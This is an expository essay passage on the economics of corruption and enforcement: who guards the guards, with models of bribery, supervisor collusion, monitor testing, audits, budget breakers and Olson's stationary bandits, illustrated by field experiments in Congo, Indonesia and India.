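Station staff in Kinshasa each made an average of at least $2,572 a month from bribes, while a commander's official wage was $103. If they faced a one-in-five chance of dismissal each month, the wage condition would require a premium of about $10,300 a month, a hundred times a commander's wage. This assumes that someone above them wants to catch them.

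The condition also assumes that an honest guard keeps his job, which may be false if his superior lives off bribes. Commanders in Kinshasa could not dismiss street officers, but they could keep them from working. One officer described a colleague who had not brought in enough vehicles, so his commander took away the vest he needed to work the street.

Suppose that an honest guard loses his post with chance m because he brings in too little money. Honesty then pays only if

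(d − m)(w − v) ≥ (1 − d)b

If m is 0.1 in the earlier example, the premium needed to stop a bribe of 100 rises from 400 to 800. If m is 0.2, the same as the chance of dismissal for taking bribes, no premium is enough. If m is any higher, raising the guard's pay makes him more corrupt, because he has more to lose by disappointing his superior. Higher pay makes a guard more obedient to whoever controls his job, so it reduces bribe-taking only if that person wants him to be honest.

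Superiors can also take part of the pay rise. If a commander takes 30% of a premium of 400, only 280 is left to deter the guard from taking bribes. The trial registration for *The Moral Economy of Supervisor Kickbacks and Its Significance for Corruption* describes an experiment that topped up the income of Kinshasa's traffic officers and measured how much they passed on to their superiors. According to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, managers took 30% of the extra income, but almost only when the top-up left some teams richer than others. They may have wanted to prevent conflict among their subordinates as well as enrich themselves. When all officers get the same rise, as in Ghana, managers may therefore take less of it.

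In *The Effect of Supervisor Collusion on the Spread of Corruption*, Xie, Lameke and colleagues also estimate that collusion can explain a 54-fold increase in the wage needed to deter officers from cheating. The work is still in progress, but if the estimate holds, the government could not realistically end bribery in the agency through pay alone.

### Punishing the official but not the citizen

People who pay bribes usually know the official is corrupt, so they could help catch him. Many countries discourage this by punishing both sides equally. In 2011, Basu proposed that people who pay harassment bribes should face no penalty, so they can report the official safely.

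Verma and Sengupta tested the proposal in a model with two kinds of official, those who demand bribes and those who don't. Citizens can pay silently, pay and complain, or refuse to pay. Suppose the bribe is 40, complaining costs 10, the penalty is 200 and a complaint leads to prosecution 40% of the time. The table compares paying and complaining with paying silently.

| Law | Expected gain or loss from complaining |
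|---|---|
| Equal penalties | −10 − 0.4 × 200 = −90 |
| Penalty for the official only | −10 |
| Penalty for the official only, and the citizen gets the bribe back | −10 + 0.4 × 40 = +6 |

Immunity greatly reduces what a citizen loses by complaining, but she gains from complaining only if she also gets her money back. In the model, immunity without a refund can still end bribery if enough citizens complain at the start. An official loses 40 on average when he demands a bribe from someone who complains, so officials may become honest before the complainers give up.

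A refund also gives officials a reason to keep their demands modest. In the example, a citizen who has paid less than 25 loses by complaining, because 40% of her bribe is less than the 10 it costs her to complain. In Verma and Sengupta's simulations with refunds, corrupt officials survived under some conditions only if they asked for moderate bribes.

In the model, immunity failed to stop bribery when prosecution was unlikely, penalties were light, and bribes and the cost of complaining were high. Verma and Sengupta report that in laboratory experiments, immunity worked better when officials could not retaliate, and that refunds did not seem to help, contrary to their own model.

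These conditions are hard to meet at a roadside checkpoint. Drivers in Aceh typically offered between $0.55 and $1.10, far too little to be worth a complaint even if prosecution were certain. Officers could also retaliate, and some drivers said officers had beaten them for paying too little. Basu's proposal is better suited to larger bribes, such as those for passports or property registration, provided the citizen won't need the same official again.

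Immunity for people who pay bribes does not suit collusive bribes. An offender who bribes a guard to overlook an offence benefits from the bribe, so he has little reason to report it, and immunity makes offering it safer. Verma and Sengupta cite a study in which unequal penalties increased this kind of bribery.

### Umpires whose clients can walk away

If citizens could choose their enforcers, they could punish corruption by refusing to hire corrupt ones. *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption* (Lee, Iwasa and colleagues, 2019) models this with pairs of players who hire an umpire. Each player can cooperate by paying 0.5 to give the other a benefit of 1. Both pay the umpire a fee of 0.2. An honest umpire imposes a fine of 2 on any player who doesn't cooperate, while a corrupt one accepts a bribe of 0.2 instead, so cheating with a corrupt umpire costs less than cooperating. A player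 can pay 0.1 to find out in advance which kind of umpire they have, and leave if they would prefer the other kind.

The population moves in a cycle. When umpires are honest, players who trust them without checking do best, because not checking saves them 0.1. Corrupt umpires and cheats can then spread unnoticed. Once all the umpires are corrupt, the players settle into a mix of three-quarters cooperators, who check and leave, and one-quarter cheats, who don't check. A corrupt umpire can collect 0.4 from each player, but only when both are cheats who don't check. This happens in one game out of 16, so he averages 0.025 per player. An honest umpire gets 0.2 from every player, so honesty spreads, players stop checking, and the cycle restarts.

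In one of Lee and colleagues' simulations, honest umpires outnumbered corrupt ones by about two to one over time. In larger populations, or where players tried new strategies more often, the swings between honesty and corruption could die down and leave a steady level of corruption. Making checks on umpires cheaper helps honesty recover, but corruption returns because checking seems a waste of money when umpires are honest.

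Truck drivers in Ghana and Aceh could not use this remedy, since they had few other roads and could not choose who stopped them. In a laboratory experiment published in 2017, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues put players in a similar position, in a public goods game where a leader could punish group members and accept bribes from them. The possibility of bribery reduced contributions to the common pot by about a quarter. Giving leaders more power to punish reduced contributions further, though it usually raises them when leaders can't take bribes.

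The researchers then tried two remedies: making leaders' actions visible and giving leaders a personal share in the common pot. Both could help, but when leaders were weak and the pot brought low returns, the remedies could reduce contributions even more. One possible reason is that transparency shows people how common bribery is. In Lee and colleagues' model, a player who learns that an umpire is corrupt can refuse to hire him, but members of these groups had no other leader to choose.

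## Guarding the guards: chains, circles and tests

In Muthukrishna's experiment, the leader had no superior who could punish him for taking bribes. Appointing a supervisor may not solve this, because the supervisor may take bribes too. Immanuel Kant described the same problem in politics in *Idea for a Universal History* (1784). He argued that people who live together need a master to make them respect the law, but that the master is himself a man who needs a master. Kant called this the hardest problem humanity faces and the last it would solve, and he thought a perfect solution impossible.

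The regress of guardians turns this difficulty into an argument that enforcement can never work. It has five premises:

1. Every guard can gain by abusing his position, and he will do so unless someone stops him.
2. Only another guard can stop him.
3. The other guard must be someone new, who is not already part of the chain.
4. A guard who abuses his position does not restrain the person he watches.
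5. The supply of guards is limited.

However long the chain is, its last guard has nobody above him, so he abuses his position. The guard below him is then free to do the same, and so on down to the first guard. The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks enforcement sometimes works must reject at least one of its premises.

James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, argued in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788) that officials could guard one another. He accepted that officials are no angels and that a government able to control its people must also control itself. He expected elections to be the main check. As a further precaution, he wanted to divide power among several branches and give the officials in each the means and a personal motive to resist the others. A president who wants to keep his powers will oppose a legislature that tries to take them, so neither needs a new guard above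 it. But this works only while their ambitions conflict. If one party holds every branch, officials may gain more by protecting one another.

### Legal games and true games

Hurwicz approached the problem through game theory. An economist who designs a tax or an auction usually considers only the moves that the rules allow, which make up what Hurwicz calls the legal game. In the true game, people can also make illegal moves. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, gives the example of chess, where either player could grab the other's king. The truck driver with an overweight load could pay the fine, which is a legal move, or bribe the guard, which is possible only in the true game.

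Some economists argue that a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only his own strategy, needs no enforcement. Hurwicz replies that they have compared only legal strategies, and that a player with no better legal move may still have a better illegal one. Enforcement succeeds when the consequences in the true game, which includes illegal moves, make those moves less attractive than legal ones. This has to hold for guards as well as for the people they watch.

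Hurwicz thought it often does hold, for several reasons. The simplest is that some penalties need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. He considered these the least important.

A better hope lies in people Hurwicz called intervenors, whose ethics rule out corruption and who have the power, money or standing to restrain the guards below them. They are exceptions to the premise that every guard will abuse his position unless someone stops him, and a chain of guards needs only one of them at the top. Hurwicz thought such people were rare but did exist, and gave the example of judges who honestly try to apply the constitution. They are hard to find because corrupt candidates also have good reason to seem honest.

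Voters can also end the chain. Even if the police and their supervisors are both corrupt, elected supervisors have a reason to make the police behave, because voters can remove them. Voters are at the top of this chain and also at the bottom, because they are the people the police are supposed to protect. No further guard is needed, provided that elections are free and voters learn what the officials have done. But finding out takes effort and the benefit is shared with everyone, so many voters will leave it to others.

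Ambition can have the same effect among officials who never face an election. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Senior judicial officials then set up a sting and prosecuted the corrupt staff. The operation advanced these officials' careers and protected them from blame, so they gained more by exposing corruption than by joining it, even if they were not unusually honest. Commanders in Kinshasa's traffic police had the opposite incentive because they lived off their officers' bribes.

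### Three guards in a circle

The regress also fails if guards can watch one another. In Hurwicz's example, guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, which closes the circle. Hurwicz says three guards are enough if watching someone makes that person honest.

A watcher deters a guard only if he reports enough of the guard's offences. Suppose a guard gains 10 by cheating and loses 30 if his watcher reports him. If the watcher notices and reports every offence, cheating leaves the guard 20 worse off. If the watcher notices only one offence in four, the expected penalty falls to 7.5, which is less than the guard gains by cheating.

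A watcher may also notice an offence and say nothing. If guards who cheat never report anyone, each guard does best to behave as he expects his watcher to behave. The same three guards, watching one another in a circle and facing the same penalties, can therefore all be honest or all cheat.

Even an honest circle may fail if the guards can make a deal. If the treasure is worth 300, three guards can steal it and keep 100 each, and nobody is left to report them. A reward of more than 100 for the first guard to confess would break up the deal, but somebody outside the circle would have to pay it.

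Myerson points out another difficulty: a guard's duties include watching another guard. To judge guard 1, guard 2 has to know whether guard 1 watched guard 3 properly. But guard 3's job is to watch guard 2, so guard 2 ends up judging how well guard 1 supervised guard 2's own supervisor. Myerson concludes that the members of a circle can't judge one another only in pairs. They need something like a court, where all of them hear the evidence against any one of them and can see whether the judgment is fair.

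### Rules that hold because people expect them to

Hurwicz considered a strict test of enforcement, which requires that every illegal move be worse than some legal one whatever other people do. But he noted that even a normally law-abiding person may do better by breaking the law when everyone else does. Myerson therefore proposed a weaker test, under which a set of rules is enforceable if, as long as everybody else obeys them, each person has a legal move that is better than any illegal one. The honest circle passes this test when its guards notice every offence, even though its members would cheat if they expected the others to.

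Many incompatible sets of rules can pass this test. Myerson observes that anybody could write a rival constitution on a bigger piece of parchment and start acting on it. But officials who accept the existing constitution would punish this as treason, partly because they expect other people to back them. If everyone expected the rival constitution to prevail, the same officials could be the traitors. Culture and tradition settle which rules people expect others to follow, much as two people who have lost each other in a city may both go to the best-known landmark.

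On this view, people throughout a society guard its highest officials, so the premise that each guard must be someone new is false. But shared expectations can sustain bad rules as well as good ones. Myerson's test doesn't favour the honest circle over the corrupt one, and it doesn't explain how to get from one to the other.

Officials also need to gain by enforcing the rules. Like Becker and Stigler, Myerson expects a state to reward powerful officials very well so that they have much to lose. This tempts the ruler to falsely convict an official, withhold the reward and sell the post to someone else.

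He illustrates this with a model of a provincial governor who can secretly gain 6 a year by governing corruptly. The ruler sees only the crises in her province, which happen on average once every two years if she is honest and twice a year if she is corrupt. Corruption therefore brings 1.5 extra crises a year, so she must lose 6/1.5 = 4 for each crisis to be deterred from it. She could also rebel, which would be worth 10 to her, so the value of her expected future rewards must never fall below 10.

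If those rewards are worth 14 when a crisis occurs, she must be left with 10 on average after it. In Myerson's solution, the ruler holds a trial. He reinstates her at 14 with a probability of 10/14, or about 71%, and otherwise dismisses her with nothing. But if a new governor would pay 5 for the post, the ruler always prefers to dismiss her, because he will owe 14 to whoever governs and only a newcomer will pay him.

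A governor can trust such a trial only if people the ruler depends on are watching it. Myerson thinks this is one reason rulers have kept courts and councils. Courtiers who see the ruler cheat one of them will stop expecting their own rewards, and he may lose the supporters who keep him in power. His subordinates can therefore restrain him together when none could alone. They have less reason to object if he mistreats people outside the court.

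### Testing the monitor

A monitor often sees things that his employer does not, so the employer can't tell whether he is doing his job. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), the economist David Rahman worked out how to pay such a monitor. His 2010 draft begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to check every night that the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a flat wage, he can skip the count and tell her all is well. If she pays him only when he finds a mismatch, he can report one every night without counting.

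Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch. On the other nights, she pays him only if he reports none. Suppose she takes money one night in ten and Bob would need at least $5 to be willing to count. If he never counts and always reports that the till is correct, he gets his wage nine times out of ten. Counting gets him the tenth wage too, so he will count if a tenth of his wage is more than $5, meaning his wage is above $50. If she took money every other night, any wage above $10 would be enough.

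This works only if waiters steal from the till less often than Ann does. Bob loses his wage if he reports a mismatch caused by a waiter's theft, but he will take that risk if Ann is more likely than a waiter to have taken the money.

In Rahman's main example, an owner employs a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. She secretly tells Friday to work on most days and to shirk on a few, and she pays Robinson only if his report matches her instruction. Suppose working takes Friday effort worth $1, checking takes Robinson the same, and she tells Friday to shirk on a tenth of days. For a correct report, she pays Robinson $2.22 if she told Friday to work and $20 if she told him to shirk. The table shows what Robinson can expect on a day when she asks him to check.

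| What Robinson does | Average pay | Average pay minus effort |
|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports what he saw | 0.9 × $2.22 + 0.1 × $20 = $4 | $3 |
| Rests and reports that Friday worked | 0.9 × $2.22 = $2 | $2 |
| Rests and reports that Friday shirked | 0.1 × $20 = $2 | $2 |

Checking is Robinson's best choice. The payments in Rahman's own example are half as large, which leaves Robinson indifferent between checking and resting. The owner doesn't need him to check every day. If she asks him to check on a randomly chosen fifth of days, without telling Friday which, she can pay Friday $10 whenever Robinson confirms that Friday worked as instructed. When she tells Friday to work, he then has a one-in-five chance of $10, worth $2 on average, for $1 of effort.

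The owner loses Friday's output on the days she tells him to shirk. She can make those days rarer, but she then has to offer Robinson a larger reward for spotting them. If she told Friday to shirk one day in a hundred, she would have to pay Robinson $200 for a correct report. Rahman notes that she could avoid the lost output by giving Friday a harmless instruction instead, such as to change the colour of his socks.

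The scheme undermines the premise that only another guard can stop a guard. Nobody watches Robinson, but the owner sometimes knows the right answer in advance, and Robinson can't tell when his own answer is wrong. Employers use similar tests in practice. US airport security managers project images of bombs onto baggage inspectors' screens, and police departments in New York and Oakland dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in.

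The owner could still cheat by lying about the instructions she gave. To prevent this, Rahman adds a second worker and has Robinson and the workers pay one another. When Robinson's report is right, he pays the workers who worked. When he is wrong about one worker, he pays a penalty to the other, and when he is wrong about both, he pays both a very large penalty. The payments always sum to zero, so the owner neither gains nor loses by telling the truth, and Rahman concludes that nobody needs to monitor her. But she also has no reason to prefer honesty, so even a small bribe from one of the others could persuade her to lie.

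### Collusion between supervisor and supervised

Rahman acknowledges that Robinson and Friday can defeat his scheme by talking to each other. If Friday reveals his instruction each day, Robinson can report it without checking. Friday can then shirk even when his instruction was to work, and both still get paid. Changing the payments can give Friday a slight reason to mislead Robinson, but it can't stop Robinson from buying the information.

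Jean Tirole had made this kind of collusion central to the theory of organisations in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). His model has an owner, a supervisor and a worker. Suppose a worker who passes off an easy job as a hard one gains 40 at the owner's expense. The supervisor sometimes gets proof that the job was easy. He can hide this proof but can't forge it, and the worker would pay him up to 40 to hide it. To see the proof, the owner must offer the supervisor at least as much as the worker would, and if that is 40, supervision saves her nothing.

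Secret deals are usually less efficient than open ones, which gives the owner an advantage. If the risk of discovery makes a bribe of 40 worth only 30 to the supervisor, the owner can outbid the worker with a reward slightly above 30 and save almost 10. She can also reduce the worker's gain from lying by making the pay for easy and hard jobs more similar. If lying gains him only 20, a reward slightly above 15 is enough. However, the smaller difference in pay may lead him to put less effort into jobs that really are hard.

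A guard who would take a bribe can therefore still be useful if someone pays him more to be honest. This weakens the first premise of the regress, but the argument depends on evidence that supervisors can't forge. If they can forge it, the reward encourages false accusations like those Kinshasa's officers made to meet their quotas.

Employers can also make collusion riskier by planting informants. Investigators in New York's police department sent honest officers to join groups of corrupt ones. There were only a few informants, but the criminologist Lawrence Sherman, whom Rahman quotes, thought they may have deterred other officers because nobody could be sure who would keep quiet.

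### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

If auditors are corruptible, officials facing more audits might just share what they steal with the auditors. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested this in 608 Javanese villages that were about to build roads with government grants, typically of about $8,800. Villages normally had a 4% chance of an audit by the government's development audit agency. Olken randomly chose groups of neighbouring villages, 283 in all, and his staff told them before construction began that the agency would certainly audit their project. The agency confirmed this by letter about two months later. The auditors were to read out their findings at a public meeting in the village.

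To measure theft, he sent engineers to dig ten holes in each finished road and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some material is always lost during construction, so he also built four short test roads to find out how much loss was normal. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent.

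In villages not promised an audit, about 28% of reported road spending was missing, compared with 19% in villages that expected one. The estimated effect ranges from 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the method, and Olken puts it at about 8. Almost all the missing money came from overstated quantities rather than inflated prices, which auditors can check more easily.

The threat of an audit seems to have reduced the amount of missing money, because the engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and villages that had also been audited during construction did no better than the rest. The result counts against the premise that a corruptible guard restrains nobody. Olken found only that the auditors were not completely corrupt. Villages they rated higher for administration tended to have less money missing. Reading the findings aloud may also have left auditors with less to offer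 in return for bribes, though the experiment did not test this separately.

Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, which would not prove theft in court. Project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives in villages that expected an audit, perhaps because the auditors did not check who was working.

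Elections seem to have made the audits more effective. Olken estimated that audits reduced missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years. This fits Hurwicz's argument about voters, who can act on an auditor's findings even when prosecutors do not.

Villagers were less successful at checking the spending. In some villages, Olken distributed 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where project officials explained their spending, and in others he added anonymous comment forms. About 40% more people attended, but on average the missing spending hardly changed. The invitations reduced the theft of wages, which individual villagers had a strong reason to notice, but not of building materials, which were three-quarters of the cost. The comment forms reduced theft only when schools distributed all of them, so that village leaders could not steer them to their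 supporters.

A later analysis, *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista 2020), found that the invitations and comment forms greatly reduced missing spending in villages without a promised audit but had no effect in villages with one. The average across all villages may therefore obscure the effect. If this is right, adding a second set of guards may achieve little, because people stop watching when they think a professional is doing it for them.

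### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An auditor may have more to gain from the firm he audits than from the public he reports to. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. An audit firm could work at the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and dishonest auditors could lose their licence. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of most plants would have cost around 40,000, which suggests that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

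Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants. The experiment made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
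- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

The colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, and 73% of their readings were just below it. The colleges found that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit. Across all the pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that the plant complied.

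The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported fewer compliant readings at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so better auditors joining the new system does not explain the drop. The firms' honesty depended on who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone rechecked their work.

Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

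Because the experiment introduced the changes together, it can't isolate the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when payment for accuracy began, which suggests that the payment had its own effect. But the changes depend on each other. Random checks would do less if plants still chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would keep bringing in work. Without checks, auditors could take a higher fee and still invent the readings.

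The problem extends beyond pollution. Companies commonly choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, and many borrowers pay the agencies that rate their debt. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by borrowers probably had more business at stake. Auditors are therefore more likely to be accurate if those they audit can't choose, pay or dismiss them. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015. The organization that funded the experiment, 3ie, reports that the new rules cited the experiment's findings.

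The Gujarat experiment weakens the premise that only another guard can stop a guard, since changing who pays an auditor removes much of his reason to lie. It also suggests that a small number of guards can be enough. If each level of checkers repeats a fifth of the work of the level below, 125 auditors need 25 checkers, who need five more, who need one. That makes 31 people to check 125, although Hurwicz worried that guards might run out even if each could watch several others. Nobody checks the last checker, so the system still depends on finding one honest person, which is easier than finding 125.

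## Enforcers who keep the surplus: owners, outside guarantors and rulers

The last checker in a chain might not need to be honest if he bore the full loss from his negligence. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz built a theory of the firm on this idea in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). When two men load a truck together, the loaded truck doesn't show how hard each lifted, so each is tempted to leave the lifting to the other. A monitor can watch for slackers, but he may slack too. Alchian and Demsetz proposed making him the residual claimant, who pays everyone else an agreed amount and keeps whatever is left.

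Suppose a crew of five earns 1,000 a day when everyone works, and the monitor pays each worker 160 and keeps the remaining 200. If he fails to notice an idler and the day's earnings fall by 100, he loses the whole 100. If he and the workers split the earnings equally, he would lose only about 17. Alchian and Demsetz also wanted the monitor to be free to replace individual workers and to sell his position. A buyer will pay more for the position if the crew works well, so even a monitor close to retirement gains by preventing idleness.

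Workers can also hire a monitor and keep the surplus themselves. Anti-Dismal's *cheung on alchian and demsetz* (2015) repeats the economist Steven Cheung's anecdote about men who hauled boats up a fast stretch of the Yangtze while an overseer whipped them. When an American passenger demanded an end to the cruelty, the captain told her that the men owned the right to haul boats there and had hired the overseer themselves. They could presumably dismiss him too, but he had less to lose from a badly hauled boat than an owner would.

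Holmstrom and Tirole (1987), in *The Theory of the Firm*, doubted that Alchian and Demsetz had described real companies. Outside small businesses, the people who supervise workers rarely keep the profits, and the shareholders who do keep them hardly supervise anyone. Partnerships and cooperatives also have supervisors, so supervision can't be what distinguishes companies from them. In a large company, then, the residual claimant is usually at the top of another chain of supervisors who need supervising themselves.

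A monitor who keeps the surplus has a reason to underpay diligent workers as well as to catch idle ones. In the crew of five, he would gain 50 a day by finding a pretext to withhold 10 from each worker. The workers' ability to leave or take him to court stops him, but only if they know what he owes them. When the chemical company Du Pont tied pay in its fibres division to profits in 1988, a union representative asked how workers would know whether they had reached the target. Managers could shift profits between years without breaking any accounting rule.

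### The outsider who collects when a team fails

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström proposed an enforcer who doesn't monitor the workers. He began by showing why a team that divides all its output among its members can't get the best effort from all of them. If the team produces y and worker i receives sᵢ(y), the worker has the right incentive only if he gets the full value of each extra unit, so that sᵢ′ = 1. But when two workers divide the whole output, their shares of an extra unit must add up to one, s₁′ + s₂′ = 1, so they can't both receive all of it.

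In a large team, the incentive almost vanishes. 鵜野 (2024), in *階層組織の失敗* ("The Failure of Hierarchical Organisations"), calculates that a Du Pont marketing specialist who cut $10,000 from the advertising budget would have received 25 cents if half the saving had gone into a bonus pool shared equally by 20,000 employees.

Holmström proposed an outside guarantor who takes the team's output when it misses its target. Economists call this guarantor a "budget breaker", because the workers' pay no longer adds up to what they produce. Suppose that two workers produce 100 if both work and 60 if one shirks, and that working costs each of them effort worth 20. If they always share the output equally, a worker whose partner works gets 50 − 20 = 30 by working and 60 / 2 = 30 by shirking, so he has no reason to work. If the guarantor takes all the output when it falls below 100, the shirker gets nothing.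 Each worker then does better to work, as long as he expects the other to do the same.

The workers could instead agree to destroy their output whenever it fell short, but nobody would believe them, because once they had produced 60, they would both prefer to share it. The guarantor's threat to take the output is believable because he wants the 60 for himself.

*The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (Eswaran and Kotwal, 1984) points out that the scheme gives the guarantor a reason to make the team fail, because he profits when it does. He can secretly offer one worker 35 to shirk, more than the 30 the worker would get from working, and keep the other 25 of the 60.

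| | Both work | The guarantor bribes one worker to shirk |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 60 |
| Bribed worker, after effort | 30 | 35 |
| Other worker, after effort | 30 | −20 |
| Outside guarantor | 0 | 25 |
| Total gain | 60 | 40 |

The deal hurts the other worker, who works and receives nothing. Eswaran and Kotwal suggest that this is why firms use such schemes less than ordinary supervision, although the schemes would save them the expense of supervisors. Adding a second guarantor to take the money from the first wouldn't help, because the second could offer the same kind of bribe.

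The team could pay the guarantor for success, but in this example it would have to give him everything it gained from cooperating. Suppose he receives a fee F when output reaches 100 and the two workers split the rest. Each worker then gains 30 − F/2 by working, so the guarantor can bribe one of them to shirk for slightly more than that and keep about 30 + F/2. He will stay honest only if F is at least that much, so F must be at least 60. Each worker would then get 20, exactly what the effort costs.

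### Can anything keep the guarantor honest?

A ban on side payments works only if someone can enforce it. The bribed worker and the guarantor both want secrecy, and the cheated worker may suspect a deal without being able to prove it. Secrecy can still make a bribe worth less to the person who takes it, as in Tirole's model. But the guarantor can offer up to 60 and the worker needs only a little over 30, so the ban stops the deal only if secrecy reduces the bribe's value to the worker by at least half.

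Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, was more hopeful. If output doesn't depend on luck and workers can see it, a shortfall shows that someone has cheated, and the workers can dismiss the guarantor. Even if they can't detect a bribe, rivals might offer to do the guarantor's job for less. Gaynor also suggested paying the guarantor a fixed fee and giving any confiscated output to charity, so that he would gain nothing from a shortfall.

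Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller answered in 1992 that employees can rarely dismiss their boss. They also thought that this power would undermine the scheme, since workers could use it to pressure the guarantor into returning the confiscated output. In real workplaces, workers often can't tell whether a machine broke down by itself or because the boss sabotaged it. A guarantor on a fixed fee has little reason to do his job carefully. He might also keep the confiscated output and say that he gave it away. If he did give it to a charity, the charity would gain by bribing workers to shirk.

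A guarantor might stay honest to protect his reputation, because a team that catches him cheating won't hire him again. As 鵜野 recounts, Hammond and Miller replied that this incentive can fail. In his last year before retirement, the guarantor has no future work to lose, so he cheats. Workers who foresee this dismiss him a year early, but that makes the previous year his last, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier year. The argument depends on everyone knowing when his career will end. If he always has a good chance of another year's work, the value of that work can keep him honest, as long as workers eventually find out about bribes.

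A team can also set its penalties so that no one expects to profit from its failure. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) describes a "massacre" contract, under which a missed target leads to punishment for every member but one, who collects what the others lose. In the example with two workers, a random draw could give one of them the whole 60 and the other nothing. A shirker would still average 30, the same as by working, but someone who dislikes risk prefers a certain 30 to an even chance of 60 or nothing. The weak point again comes after the target is missed, because before the draw both workers would rather cancel it and take 30 each.

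All these schemes need someone to set the right target, and the workers may know better than anyone else what it should be. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017), by Luis Garicano, Adam Meirowitz and Luis Rayo, gives the example of professional cycling, where each rider has private information about his form on the day. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that his team worked for a leader who was unwell when Cavendish was strong. The team's managers would not have learned which rider to support by punishing the whole team for losing.

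### Roving and stationary bandits

Unlike a guarantor, who gains when the team fails, a ruler who lives on taxes gains when his subjects prosper. The economist Mancur Olson based a theory of government on this difference. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), he describes the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed people heavily in the 1920s but also used his army to suppress bandits. Most people in his territory seem to have preferred him to the bandits.

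Olson called the warlord a stationary bandit and his competitors roving bandits. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. His victims therefore have little reason to produce anything worth stealing. A bandit who settles down and keeps the others out can collect more over the years by taking only part of each harvest. He also gains by preventing murder and building roads, since these increase the income he taxes. Olson compared him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

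A ruler who lives on tax alone still takes as much as he can. Suppose a country produces 100 without taxes and 100(1 − t) when the tax rate is t. The ruler receives 100t(1 − t), which is highest at a rate of 50%. Output falls to 50, of which he takes 25. Abolishing the tax would double output but leave him with nothing.

The ruler taxes less if he also earns part of the country's ordinary income. If he owns a share s of what remains after tax, he receives

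100(1 − t) × [t + s(1 − t)]

This is highest when t = (1 − 2s)/(2(1 − s)), as long as s is at most a half. The table gives the result for four rulers.

| Ruler's share of after-tax income | Tax rate | Output | Ruler's total income | Everyone else's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| One-fifth | 37.5% | 62.5 | 31.25 | 31.25 |
| One-third | 25% | 75 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| One-half | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

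Martin McGuire and Olson proved a general version in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996), showing that a ruling group with a large enough share of market income does not tax the rest of society for its own benefit. They applied this to democratic majorities, whose members earn wages and profits that high taxes would reduce. A majority therefore redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would, even if it is equally self-interested.

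A small stake has the opposite effect. Olson calculates that a lobby whose members earn 1% of national income gains from a subsidy until it costs the country a hundred times what the lobby receives. A ruler with a much larger share may still refuse to pay for useful projects. If he collects half of any increase in income, he will build a bridge that costs him 10 only if it adds at least 20 to national income. He will therefore reject many bridges that would benefit his subjects.

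The argument also depends on how long the ruler expects to stay. If an orchard is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last 20 years would collect 200 by leaving it alone, ignoring interest. One who expects to last five years would collect only 50, so he does better to seize it. A ruler who expects to leave very soon becomes a roving bandit again. Olson thought this gave subjects good reason to wish their king a long life, and meant that hereditary succession could help them even when the heir had no talent for ruling.

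### Armed groups in eastern Congo

*On the Origins of the State* (2020), by Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra, tests Olson's idea by comparing how armed groups in the mining areas of eastern Congo responded to rises in the prices of two minerals. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky and hard to hide. When its price soared in 2000, armed groups settled at coltan mines, taxed the ore leaving them and provided protection.

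Gold is easy to conceal, so an armed group at a mine can't tell how much a miner has found. When the price of gold rose, armed groups settled in the villages where miners spent their money rather than at the mines. They charged for permits to mine, taxed residents and set up administrations. This suggests that the groups went where they could collect taxes, not simply where there was wealth to seize.

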